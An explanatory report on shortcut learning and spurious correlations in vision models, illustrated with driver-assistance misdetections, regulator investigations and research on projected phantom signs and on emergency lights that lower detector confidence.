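# Spurious correlations and shortcut features in vision models, with cases from autonomous driving

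## How a vision model can be right for the wrong reason

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image and outputs a prediction about its contents. An image classifier gives the whole picture one label, such as "stop sign" or "lorry". An object detector draws a box around each object in a scene and labels it, and driving systems with cameras depend heavily on detectors. Most vision models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers feed the network labelled examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, so nobody writes rules for recognising a lorry.

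A vision model is scored on its answers, regardless of how it reached them. If most warning signs in the training images carry a lit amber lamp, a network that responds to amber lamps will get most warning signs right, and the error will stay hidden until the network mistakes a car's hazard lights for a warning sign. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues in its trainer's posture.

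### How engineers train a classifier and a detector

To train a classifier, people first collect images and label each one. The network turns an image's pixel values into one number per class, then rescales those numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The highest score is the classifier's confidence score. A loss function then computes a penalty from the scores and the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class, so a score of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty. It makes those changes, moves on to the next handful of images, and repeats this over many passes through the data.

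The formal name for standard training is empirical risk minimisation. In the notation of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the penalty. Engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of images they held back from training. They usually split the whole collection at random, so the test images come from the same source as the training images.

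A detector must predict where objects are as well as what they are. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) described YOLO, a design that does both in one pass. In the paper's main test, the program resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of seven by seven cells. The network predicts two boxes per cell, or 98 per image, each with a position, a width, a height and a confidence value. For each cell, it also predicts a probability for each of 20 classes. People drew the true boxes on the training images, and the loss adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true values. Most cells contain no object, and their errors would outweigh the rest, so Redmon and colleagues multiplied errors in box coordinates by 5 and confidence errors for empty boxes by 0.5.

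The confidence value in this design is the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. When the detector is in use, the program multiplies the confidence value by the class probability and discards every box whose final score falls below a detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it discards the box around a car that scores 0.49.

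*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a confidence score of 50% could mean an even chance that a perfectly placed box contains an object, or certainty that there is an object but in a badly placed box. The score also doesn't show which cue produced it, so 0.99 from the outline of a sign looks the same as 0.99 from the lamp above it. YOLO processes the full image, and Redmon and colleagues considered this a strength because their detector mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, an earlier detector that judged patches. But processing the full image also means that the road, the sky and nearby lamps can affect the score.

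### Why any cue that predicts the label will do

The formula above contains only images and labels, with no term for the reason behind an answer. Training therefore favors a weight change that makes the network respond to lamps as much as one that makes it respond to shapes, if both reduce the penalty equally. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe the difficulty as one of too many solutions, since infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training examples perfectly and developers have limited control over which one training finds.

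Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers controlled for location, it dropped to random guessing. At least three rules would have worked on pictures with the original arrangement: judge the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, although a person setting the task would have meant shape. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have relied on location in this way.

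Geirhos and colleagues use cases like this to define a shortcut by elimination. Many decision rules fail on the training images. Others overfit, which means they work on the training images but fail on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on images that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is called distribution shift. By this definition, shortcuts survive ordinary quality control because a random split draws the test images from the same source as the training images.

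Networks often rely on the lamp when the shape would have worked as well, in large part because the lamp is easier to learn.

### Core features, spurious correlations and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the image that makes the label correct, such as the shape and symbol of a road sign. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between the label and a feature that does not make the label correct. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses to decide. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts in this way, and the two require different evidence. Counting how often lit lamps appear with each label in a photo collection can establish a spurious correlation, but establishing a shortcut requires showing that the model's output depends on the lamp.

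Steinmann and colleagues also divide spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time in front of water than landbirds do, so even a random sample of bird photographs would link water to waterbirds. The Waterbirds dataset recreates this link on purpose by placing cut-out birds on chosen backgrounds. Other correlations come from the way people collect the data. If every available picture of a waterbird came from a photographer who signs the prints, the signature would predict "waterbird" in that dataset and nowhere else. Collecting more varied pictures can remove the link with the signature, but a larger representative sample will still link water to waterbirds. Geirhos and colleagues likewise found no sign that making a dataset orders of magnitude larger removes the opportunities for shortcuts.

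Calling a correlation "spurious" involves a judgement. In statistics the word means non-causal, but Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers closely and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not have used it, or because it did harm. A correlation can be spurious on one of these grounds and not on another, and the verdict can change with the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that if someone wanted to sort the bird pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird a spurious one. This is less of a worry for road signs, because traffic law defines what a stop sign is.

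*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, once the core feature is known, it still adds information about the label during training but adds none in use. This definition fits the lamp on a distant sign at dusk, which is easy to see when the sign's shape is not. It does not fit location in the stars and moons example, because shape alone determines the label and location adds nothing. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe that the field still lacks a single definition, and they propose one that compares how strongly a model errs by following one feature rather than another. They prove that, where a core feature exists, any model with accuracy above zero and below 100% has some shortcut relative to it. Because this applies to every imperfect model, the definition is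 of little help in deciding whether a particular driving error came from a shortcut.

### A worked example with an amber light

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has 10,000 training crops, small pictures cut from camera frames. Half show warning signs, and 4,750 of those 5,000 signs have a lit amber beacon. The other half show vehicles, and 250 of those 5,000 vehicles have their hazard lights on.

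The label and the light divide the crops into four groups, each made up of all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. One rule calls anything with an amber light a sign. Another goes by shape and is right 93% of the time in every group, with errors because some crops are blurred or far away.

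| Group | Crops | "Amber light means sign" | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, beacon lit | 4,750 | 100% | 93% |
| Signs, beacon unlit | 250 | 0% | 93% |
| Vehicles, hazard lights off | 4,750 | 100% | 93% |
| Vehicles, hazard lights on | 250 | 0% | 93% |
| All crops (average accuracy) | 10,000 | 95% | 93% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 93% |

The amber rule makes 500 mistakes and the shape rule makes 700, so a procedure that minimizes mistakes picks the amber rule. The amber rule also scores 95% on a test set with the same proportions, so the engineer has no reason to look further. But on a road where a breakdown has led every driver to switch on the hazard lights, the rule classifies every vehicle as a sign. The choice between the rules depends on the proportion of exceptions in the data, which the engineer may never have counted. With more than 350 exceptions in each class instead of 250,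 the shape rule would also have had the higher average accuracy.

A real network can combine cues, but in these data that would not prevent the error. Suppose that the shape rule's errors occur at random, regardless of whether the lights are on. A lit amber lamp then multiplies the odds of "sign" by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), while a vehicle's shape divides them by about 13.3 (0.93 divided by 0.07). For a vehicle with a clear outline and its hazard lights on, the odds come to 1.43 to 1 in favour of "sign", a confidence score of about 0.59. Even the most accurate possible use of both cues therefore mislabels every vehicle in that group. The score is lower than when light and shape agree, where it is above 0.99, so a system that discards everything below 0.7 would throw out the false sign and report nothing where a vehicle stands.

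Experiments produce the same pattern. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a common network, ResNet-18, to decide whether a small red square was dark or bright. In 98% of the images in each class, the brightness of the background predicted the class. The network labelled all 800 training images correctly, including the 16 exceptions, which it had in effect memorised. It scored 97.5% on 200 validation images with the same proportions. On a test set with 400 images from each of the four groups, it scored 51.1%, close to chance, and only 1.8% in the worst group. Delzer and Bender followed normal practice and kept the version of the network with the best validation accuracy, but this did not prevent the failure because the validation set held two images from each rare group, far too few for a useful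 measurement.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network's average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy was 41.1% in the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and sex.

However, to compute worst-group accuracy, someone must first suspect that hazard lights may be a shortcut and label whether they are on in each image.

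### Three failures that look alike from outside

Suppose a car's camera system labels a parked breakdown truck with flashing amber lights as a warning sign, and the car slows down. At least three faults could have caused this error.

The system may have taken the shortcut described in the worked example. Or the training images may never have included a truck of this build, which would make the label a poor guess about an unfamiliar input. The truck may also be carrying a real warning sign to a construction site. In that case, the detector has recognised the sign correctly, and the mistake is treating a sign on a truck bed as one that applies to the road.

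*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical distinction between shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs. It considers features that do not determine the label and compares their distributions in training, p, and in testing, q. Diversity shift occurs when a feature z appears in only one of the two settings, so that p(z)·q(z) = 0. Correlation shift occurs when z appears in both but its link to the label y changes, so that p(y|z) differs from q(y|z). Amber light is an example of correlation shift, because 95% of the crops with an amber light in the invented data are signs, while in a queue of stopped cars the share might be close to zero. Identifying the right shift matters because most of the special training methods that Ye and colleagues tested beat standard training on at most one of the two.

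*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines an unfamiliar input, or corner case, as one whose probability under the training data is close to zero. It can be a new kind of object in an ordinary street, or an ordinary street in fog if the training images contain no fog. The vehicles with hazard lights in the worked example are not corner cases, because the training set contains 250 of them, but the amber rule still fails on them.

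Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) study errors of context in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. They start from reports of Tesla cars that reacted to unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. They argue that these detections were arguably correct, and that the errors came from how the objects related to their surroundings. They rebuilt such scenes in a driving simulator, using an off-the-shelf detector and a hand-written planner that stopped for any stop sign detected. In every anomalous scene, the simulated car stopped somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection. A detector that names objects correctly and a planner with a fixed rule can therefore produce this error without a shortcut.

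A fuller description of the scene does not always help. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one trained on images and text together), on a picture of a billboard with a stop sign on it. GPT-4o classed the scene as normal and described the sign as a useful safety reminder.

Whether a mistake counts as a context error or a shortcut depends on what the label means. Elhafsi and colleagues note that common driving datasets, such as BDD100K, do not distinguish working traffic lights from lights that a driver should disregard. A detector that marks traffic lights carried on a truck is right if the label means "traffic light", but wrong if it means "traffic light that applies to this car". Under the second meaning, the appearance of the light is a spurious feature that almost always accompanies the right answer.

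An investigator with access to the model and its training data can usually tell the three faults apart. The investigator edits the image to turn off the truck's amber lights and changes nothing else. If the label changes to "vehicle", the lights determined the original label, and counting amber lights in the training data shows whether there was a correlation to learn. If the label stays wrong, searching the training images for similar trucks shows whether the input was unfamiliar. An error of context can be identified by looking at the box, because a person would agree with its label. Someone who has only a dashcam clip can make only this last check.

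## The moon, flags and warning lights read as traffic signals and signs

Most public evidence of cars mistaking other things for traffic signals or signs comes from owners' short videos, and nearly all of them show Teslas. This is weak evidence that other makes err less, because a Tesla's dashboard screen displays the vehicles, lane lines and traffic lights that the software detects. An owner can therefore film a false traffic light as it appears. In a car without such a screen, nobody would notice the same error unless the car braked.

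Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control in April 2020 as an optional beta feature of its driver assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). These systems steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible. According to the chapter of the same name in Tesla's Model S manual, the feature uses the forward cameras, GPS and map data. It slows the car for every traffic light it detects, including green, blinking yellow and unlit ones, and stops the car unless the driver presses the accelerator. The screen shows a light in bold if the car will respond to it and faded if the car will ignore it, for example because the light is over another lane.

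In the same chapter, Tesla warns that the feature may "inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign" and slow the car unexpectedly. Press coverage of most of the cases from 2020 and 2021 contains no more specific comment from the company.

### Round, red and yellow things

Soon after the launch, an owner posted a video of his car approaching a roadside Burger King sign on a 40 mph road. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon, billboards* (Business Insider, 2021) reported that the software mistook the sign for a stop sign and that the car began to slow, then carried on. According to a machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign, Prompting Safety Concerns*, the car stopped, but Business Insider's account is probably right because it describes the video itself.

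A Burger King sign has neither the octagonal shape nor the word STOP, so something else it shares with stop signs triggered the detection, most likely its red colour and roadside position. The detection also disappeared as the car got closer, which fits a cue that a camera can pick up from far away, before the outline and lettering are clear.

Tesla fixed the error in a later software update. Business Insider did not report how, which matters because the network might still react to other red signs if engineers only added pictures of Burger King signs to the training data.

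In another well-known case, a Reddit user filmed the screen of a Model 3 facing two vertical flags at a Coop service station. The software showed the flags' red letters as traffic lights. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 22 October 2020 (*Incident 97*). Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, noticed that the displayed lights flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the flags, and appeared when the letters were easiest to read.

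The wind moved the flags while the road, the service station and the map data stayed the same, which amounts to a crude version of the image-editing test from the previous section. The false lights therefore depended on the flags. But a flag that folds up hides its red area and its round letters together, so the video can't show whether the false lights came from the colour, the shape of the letters, or the way the word COOP, written downwards, stacks two circles like the lamps of a signal.

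In July 2021 an owner posted a clip of the software repeatedly showing the moon, which was low and unusually yellow, as a yellow traffic light while he drove down a highway. A second owner replied with a video of the same error. Business Insider argued that any self-driving system should recognise that the moon is hundreds of thousands of miles away, and warned that slowing at highway speed is dangerous.

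Distance is hard to judge from a single image, though. The moon is about half a degree across, and so is a 30-centimetre traffic lamp seen from about 34 metres away. After dark the lamp's housing is hard to see, so a camera records a real amber light mostly as a yellow disc on a dark background. The difference shows up over several frames. At 65 mph a car covers 34 metres in a little over a second, and in that time a real lamp appears to grow and then passes out of view, while the moon stays the same size. The repeated false detections suggest that any checks the software made across frames didn't rule out an object that never got closer.

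Owners also reported that their cars mistook the sun for a red light. One driver wrote on an owners' forum that his screen showed one yellow traffic light after another when the sun was low and slightly orange in the haze. He was using only cruise control and the car drove normally, so a false light on the screen doesn't necessarily change how the car drives.

### Real signs and signals in the wrong place

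In April 2021 another owner noticed that his car always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road. According to Business Insider, his video shows the software responding to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The picture had the octagon and the lettering, so a detector that relied only on the core features would also have marked it. Elhafsi and colleagues later reproduced this error of context in a driving simulator.

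A wrong map entry could also explain why the car stopped at the same place every time, since the feature uses map data as well. The billboard is a better explanation because it was visible there, but the owner could have settled the question by covering the picture and driving past again.

The truck carrying traffic lights is a clearer case. Futurism (2021), in *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights*, described a Model 3 travelling at upwards of 80 mph while its screen showed an endless trail of traffic lights coming down the road. The driver later posted a second video, which showed a truck ahead carrying deactivated traffic lights. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game*, the truck held three lights, and the lights on the screen seemed to fly out of the back of the truck and over the Tesla.

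The software would produce that stream if it placed each detected light at a fixed point on the road, as it would a real signal, and then detected the same lights again a little further on. If that is what happened, the detector identified the objects correctly, and the error was an assumption elsewhere in the system that traffic lights don't move.

Futurism noted that the car never seemed to brake hard. Tesla says the feature slows the car even for unlit traffic lights, so something kept these from triggering it. The feature may have been off, the software may have drawn the lights as faded, or another check may have rejected them. Futurism identifies the system that was running as Autopilot, but the AI Incident Database identifies it as FSD in *Incident 533*.

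Max Little, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham and MIT, guessed on Twitter that the training data included no trucks carrying traffic lights, and took this as a sign that recording more data would not be enough to reach full autonomy. If he was right, the truck was unfamiliar to the network, but the network still recognised the lights. More pictures of such trucks would help only if someone labelled those lights as ones to ignore.

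A similar error did lead to a crash, according to the owner of a Li L9, a Chinese SUV. CarExpert's *Active safety system mistakes billboard for reality and this is the result* says the car's emergency braking stopped it on a freeway in response to two vans pictured on a billboard above the road. The owner said another car then hit it from behind. No one was injured. CarExpert attributes the detection to the car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, but a camera was probably involved too, because distance measurements alone would show a flat board rather than two vans.

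### Flashing lamps and the missing hazard-light case

The owner of a 2018 Model 3 complained on a forum that his car was liable to mistake anything with a flashing warning light for a traffic light. He listed the lights at railway and pedestrian crossings, but said the most frequent errors involved signs that warn of a traffic signal ahead with two yellow lamps flashing in turn. The car often slowed abruptly and jerked back and forth as the lamps alternated. Pressing the accelerator usually got it past the sign. He saw no evidence that Tesla was collecting data on the problem or working to fix it.

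The car's jerking followed the alternating lamps, while the sign's shape stayed the same. The lamps may have caused the network to classify the sign as a traffic light, which would be a shortcut. Or the network may have classified it that way for some other reason, and the lamps only affected which colour it reported. Given the wrong class, the car braked as designed, because the driving feature slows for blinking yellow lights.

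Another driver, on British A-roads at night, found that Autopilot displayed the red lamps high on the back of lorries, especially fuel tankers, as traffic lights. It repeatedly announced traffic lights in 500 feet, but he noticed no unexpected braking. There were usually two or three cars between him and the lorry, which may explain much of the error, because darkness and other traffic mostly hide a lorry's outline but leave the lamps at the top visible.

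There appears to be no documented case of a car reading hazard lights as a road sign, so the lit amber lamps of the previous section remain an illustration. The closest documented cases are the tanker lamps and the flashing signs. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the error doesn't happen, because it would be hard to notice. If a car's software took a stranded vehicle's hazard lights for a flashing amber signal, the car would slow down, and the driver would think it was correctly slowing for the stranded vehicle. Crashes into emergency vehicles with flashing lights are much better documented, but in those the system failed to act on a vehicle.

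### Why a video cannot identify the cue

The table sorts these cases by the three faults from the previous section: a shortcut, an unfamiliar input and an error of context. The last column gives the change to the image that would test each diagnosis.

| Object | Fault that fits best | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Burger King sign | Shortcut: red colour, roadside position | Turn the sign blue and keep its outline |
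| COOP flag | Shortcut: red colour, round shapes in a column | Turn the letters blue, then separately make them angular |
| Low yellow moon | Shortcut or unfamiliar input | Turn the moon white, then search the training data for low moons |
| Sign announcing a signal ahead | Shortcut, or a label that covers any warning lamp | Switch the lamps off |
| Lamps on a fuel tanker | Shortcut | Switch the lamps off and keep the lorry |
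| Stop sign on a billboard | Context | Remove the picture, to rule out a map error |
| Traffic lights on a truck | Context | A look at the detector's boxes is enough |

Nobody outside Tesla could run the tests on the actual network, and no public account describes Tesla running them. The first five verdicts are therefore guesses based on resemblance. A yellow moon looks like an amber lamp to a person, and the network may have responded to the same likeness or to something else. Laboratory classifiers have turned out to rely on cues as odd as the border of an image, which nobody would have guessed from their outputs.

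A video from the driver's seat also shows the network's output only after the software has applied a detection threshold, tracked objects from frame to frame and consulted a map, and any of these steps can create or hide an error. The clips can't be used to estimate an error rate, because owners post them when the software displays the moon as a yellow light, not the thousands of times it doesn't. Tesla also changes the software every few weeks or months, so the network that made an error may have been replaced by the time anyone tries to repeat it.

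### Projected signs and a committee of models

Security researchers have studied a related error under controlled conditions by showing cars and detectors "phantoms", which are flat images of people or road signs from a projector or screen. On a closed road, a Tesla Model X with its cruise control at 18 mph slowed to 14 mph for the image of a pedestrian. In another test, a Model X stopped for a stop sign inside an advertisement on a roadside screen. The car in the first test braked even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, and the phantom had no depth for those sensors to detect.

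The researchers also tested seven published road-sign detectors, which accepted the phantoms between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. They attribute this to feature matching. A phantom has the outline, edges and colours of a real sign, and the training data contained no projections labelled as fake. In this report's terms, phantoms are a different problem from the moon, because a phantom stop sign has the octagon and the lettering, and even a detector without shortcuts would accept it.

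As a countermeasure, they built GhostBusters, a committee of four small networks that checks each sign after a detector has found it. Each network receives only one kind of evidence:

- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign would make sense there.
- The surface network sees the sign in full colour, and looks for bricks or leaves showing through.
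- The light network sees only the brightness of each pixel, since projected signs tend to be brighter than real ones.
- The depth network sees how parts of the picture shift between frames. Near and far objects shift by different amounts, while everything in a flat projection shifts together.

A fifth network combines the four results. With this filter, fewer than 1% of phantoms got through on average, and only 0.01% did in the best reported result. At a setting that rejected no real sign in the test, the committee caught 99.4% of phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained for the same task. Checking one sign took about 1.2 milliseconds, fast enough for a moving car.

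The committee performs only modestly better than the single network, but the researchers preferred it because it should be less prone to shortcuts. They expected a single network to rely on brightness, the most obvious difference between a phantom and a real sign, and then fail on new surfaces or against an attacker who corrected the brightness. Splitting the evidence among the committee's members forces the system to learn the other differences too. When the researchers attacked the models with eight known methods for fooling neural networks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50% higher than that of any single member.

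However, the test has the same weakness as ordinary testing. The images of real signs came from drives through city streets at night, and the images of phantoms came from drives past nine surfaces. The researchers trained on 80% of these images and tested on the other 20%, so any other difference between the two sets of drives could have helped separate real signs from phantoms in both training and testing. The context network also learned where signs usually stand. It would probably reject a stop sign on a billboard, but it might also reject a real one that a road worker holds up in the middle of a lane.

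### Speed limits from stickers and slip roads

Misread speed-limit signs appear in fewer viral videos but affect many more cars. Since 2024, the European Union has required new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which uses a camera, a map or both to show the current speed limit and alert the driver when it changes.

Carmakers list known errors in their manuals. Honda warns in *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* that its sign reader may display signs that "do not exist at all" when something resembles a sign in colour or shape, and may read a speed limit that applies to an exit or a side road. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists signs on other vehicles, signs on nearby roads and other numbers that the system takes for a limit. Some manuals mention lorries and buses with a speed-limit sticker on the back.

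In the May 2025 forum thread *In car speed detectors how do they know which speed limit applies*, a British driver reported that his car often showed a limit of 100 mph on the motorway. He suspected that it was reading the 100 km/h sticker on the back of a coach. If he was right, the camera read the number correctly, but the system applied a coach's limit to a car and treated km/h as mph. This would be an error of context, as with the cargo lights. No road in Britain has a limit of 100 mph, so he reasonably asked why the system had no maximum for each country.

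By contrast, the European Commission stated in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) that real numerical signs by the road should always take precedence over any other information in the car. This is sensible where a map is out of date. But the system relies on its camera to identify signs, so if a manufacturer implements the rule by trusting the camera over the map, a sticker can cause the system to disregard a correct map.

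Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety body, measured how often speed limit assist systems are wrong on real roads. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the best car in Thatcham's tests showed the right limit over 98.39% of the distance driven, but in only 90.3% of events. Another car was right in 74.3% of events. These events appear to be changes of limit, since Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reported errors at up to one in four sign changes.

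The two figures for the best car differ for the same reason that average and worst-group accuracy differ. A car covers most of its distance between signs, where it only has to keep showing the last limit to be right. Its error rate is six times as high where the system has to read something new. Thatcham's figures don't separate errors caused by stickers and slip-road signs from those caused by dirty signs or old maps, so the number caused by misleading cues is unknown.

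### What regulators have asked for since 2025

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has looked into cases of Teslas braking unnecessarily and of Teslas failing to stop when they should have.

NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking in June 2026. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, and about 25,900 reports. Typically a car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane. The agency found no collisions. In early 2022 Tesla released updates aimed at the problem, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA required no action from Tesla, but said that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists.

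Many of the drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, so the software may have mistaken shadows for obstacles. Some of Tesla's data also matched the timing of its move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and radar could have confirmed that a shadow was empty road. But people do a lot of their fast driving in good weather, and NHTSA didn't report how often shadows were present on drives where nothing happened. Without that comparison, the correlation with shadows in the complaints could itself be spurious.

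The second file, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), also concerns traffic signals. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 based on 58 reports, 14 of which involved crashes or fires, and it covers about 2.88 million vehicles. In 18 complaints and one media report, a car with FSD on failed to stay stopped for a red light, failed to stop fully, or failed to detect and display the right signal. In six other cases, the car entered an intersection against a red light and crashed, and four of these crashes caused injuries.

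These reports don't point to a single fault. Some of the cars seem to have stopped completely at the red light before driving on, so their software had probably detected a reason to stop, and the error came later. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. Investigators can learn more from an error that recurs at one place than from a single clip, because they can test the same signal at another hour or with one lamp covered.

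In December 2025, when complaints had risen to 62, the agency sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For every crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the system perceived and classified each signal, whether that reading was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map. None of the 2020 and 2021 cases includes this information. It would show whether the network misread a signal or the car ignored one that the network had read correctly, but not which part of the image caused a misreading.

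Tesla has been slow to answer NHTSA's information request. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand in January 2026, at about 300 a day. It received an extension to 23 February for most of the questions and expected to ask for another. Electrek later listed the investigation as one of three concurrent federal investigations of FSD.

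NHTSA included railway crossings in its file, and reports describe two kinds of error there. The Model 3 owner on the forum complained that the car treated crossing lights as traffic lights. More recent reports describe cars that didn't stop for them. In a letter to NHTSA on FSD and railroad crossings, published by Senator Markey's office, senators cited an NBC News investigation that found at least six owners who had near-collisions or crashes at or near tracks while using FSD. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, described a case from August 2026 on FSD 14.3.7, then the newest version. The car approached a crossing at 9 mph with the lights flashing and a train in view. It slowed but then began to cross, and the driver braked. This was at least the third such case Electrek had documented that year.

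In 2021 Business Insider wrote that it was arguably safer for Teslas to recognise too many signals than too few. Raising the detection threshold removes false detections such as the moon, but it also makes the system miss some real lights. No public evidence shows that Tesla raised its threshold, and the August incident at the crossing may have had another cause. Tesla's manual lists railway crossings among the places where the older Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control feature "may or may not stop".

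## Emergency lights that make detectors lose the car

Flashing lamps can make a car's software display a traffic light that isn't there, and they can also make an object detector stop detecting the vehicle that carries them. The most detailed evidence of the second effect is in *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025). Prompted by a series of Tesla crashes, the researchers filmed parked cars with emergency lights on the roof and measured how confidently four detectors identified them as cars. They named the effect PaniCar, after earlier calling it EpileptiCar.

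### Sixteen crashes at the roadside

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had struck vehicles at scenes where first responders were working. Most happened after dark. NHTSA said that the scenes had warnings such as emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and road cones, and that every Tesla was using Autopilot or its cruise control as it approached.

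By June 2022 the agency had dropped one crash from this group and added six, which brought the count to 16. Some of the added crashes involved crash attenuator trucks, which protect road crews by absorbing rear impacts. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reported that, in crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 65 mph travels more than 200 metres in that time. In most of the crashes the forward collision warning came on just before impact, and in about half the automatic emergency braking intervened. The cars had therefore usually detected an obstacle, but too late to avoid hitting it.

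In a WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, PaniCar researcher Ben Nassi explained why the team suspected the lights. He ruled out the type of vehicle as the cause because ambulances, police cars and fire engines have different shapes and sizes.

But these vehicles were also standing still in or beside a fast lane, often at an odd angle. Driver assistance systems of that period commonly ignored stationary objects detected by radar, because they would otherwise have braked for bridges and signs. NHTSA chose the crashes partly by the vehicles' lights, so its list can't show which of these factors was responsible. The crash it dropped involved a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on. Finding out whether the lights matter required switching them on and off while keeping everything else the same.

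### One car, with its lights off and then on

For the main test, Feldman and colleagues mounted red and blue flashing lights, bought online, on a white Honda Civic. They filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They ran every frame through four common detectors: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. All four were pretrained on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs.

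The detectors' confidence that the Civic was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN it sometimes fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD scored the car at 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

The researchers repeated the test with one-minute recordings from seven driver assistance cameras and a smartphone. Two of the cameras, the Tesla's and one from an unnamed "manufacturer C", belonged to systems that can steer and brake. The other five were dashcams with features such as collision warnings. SSD's scores became less stable in most of the recordings once the lights came on, with dips below 0.4. Feldman and colleagues used the cameras only for footage and didn't test the software that Tesla or the other makers use to interpret it.

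They also checked whether the scores rose and fell in time with the lamp. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second for all four detectors, but only when the lights were on. The researchers measured the lamp with a light sensor in a laboratory and found the same peak. This is strong evidence that the lamp drives the score, because an unrelated disturbance would be unlikely to have the same frequency.

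The effect varied greatly between the two sets of lights, one blue and the other red and blue, each with seven flashing patterns. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN found the car in 90% of frames at a detection threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. Colour probably doesn't explain the difference, because blue, yellow and red lights all widened the range of scores in a separate test. An amber beacon on a breakdown truck could therefore have the same effect as a police light. Brightness or flashing pattern may explain the difference between the two sets, but the researchers didn't test either separately.

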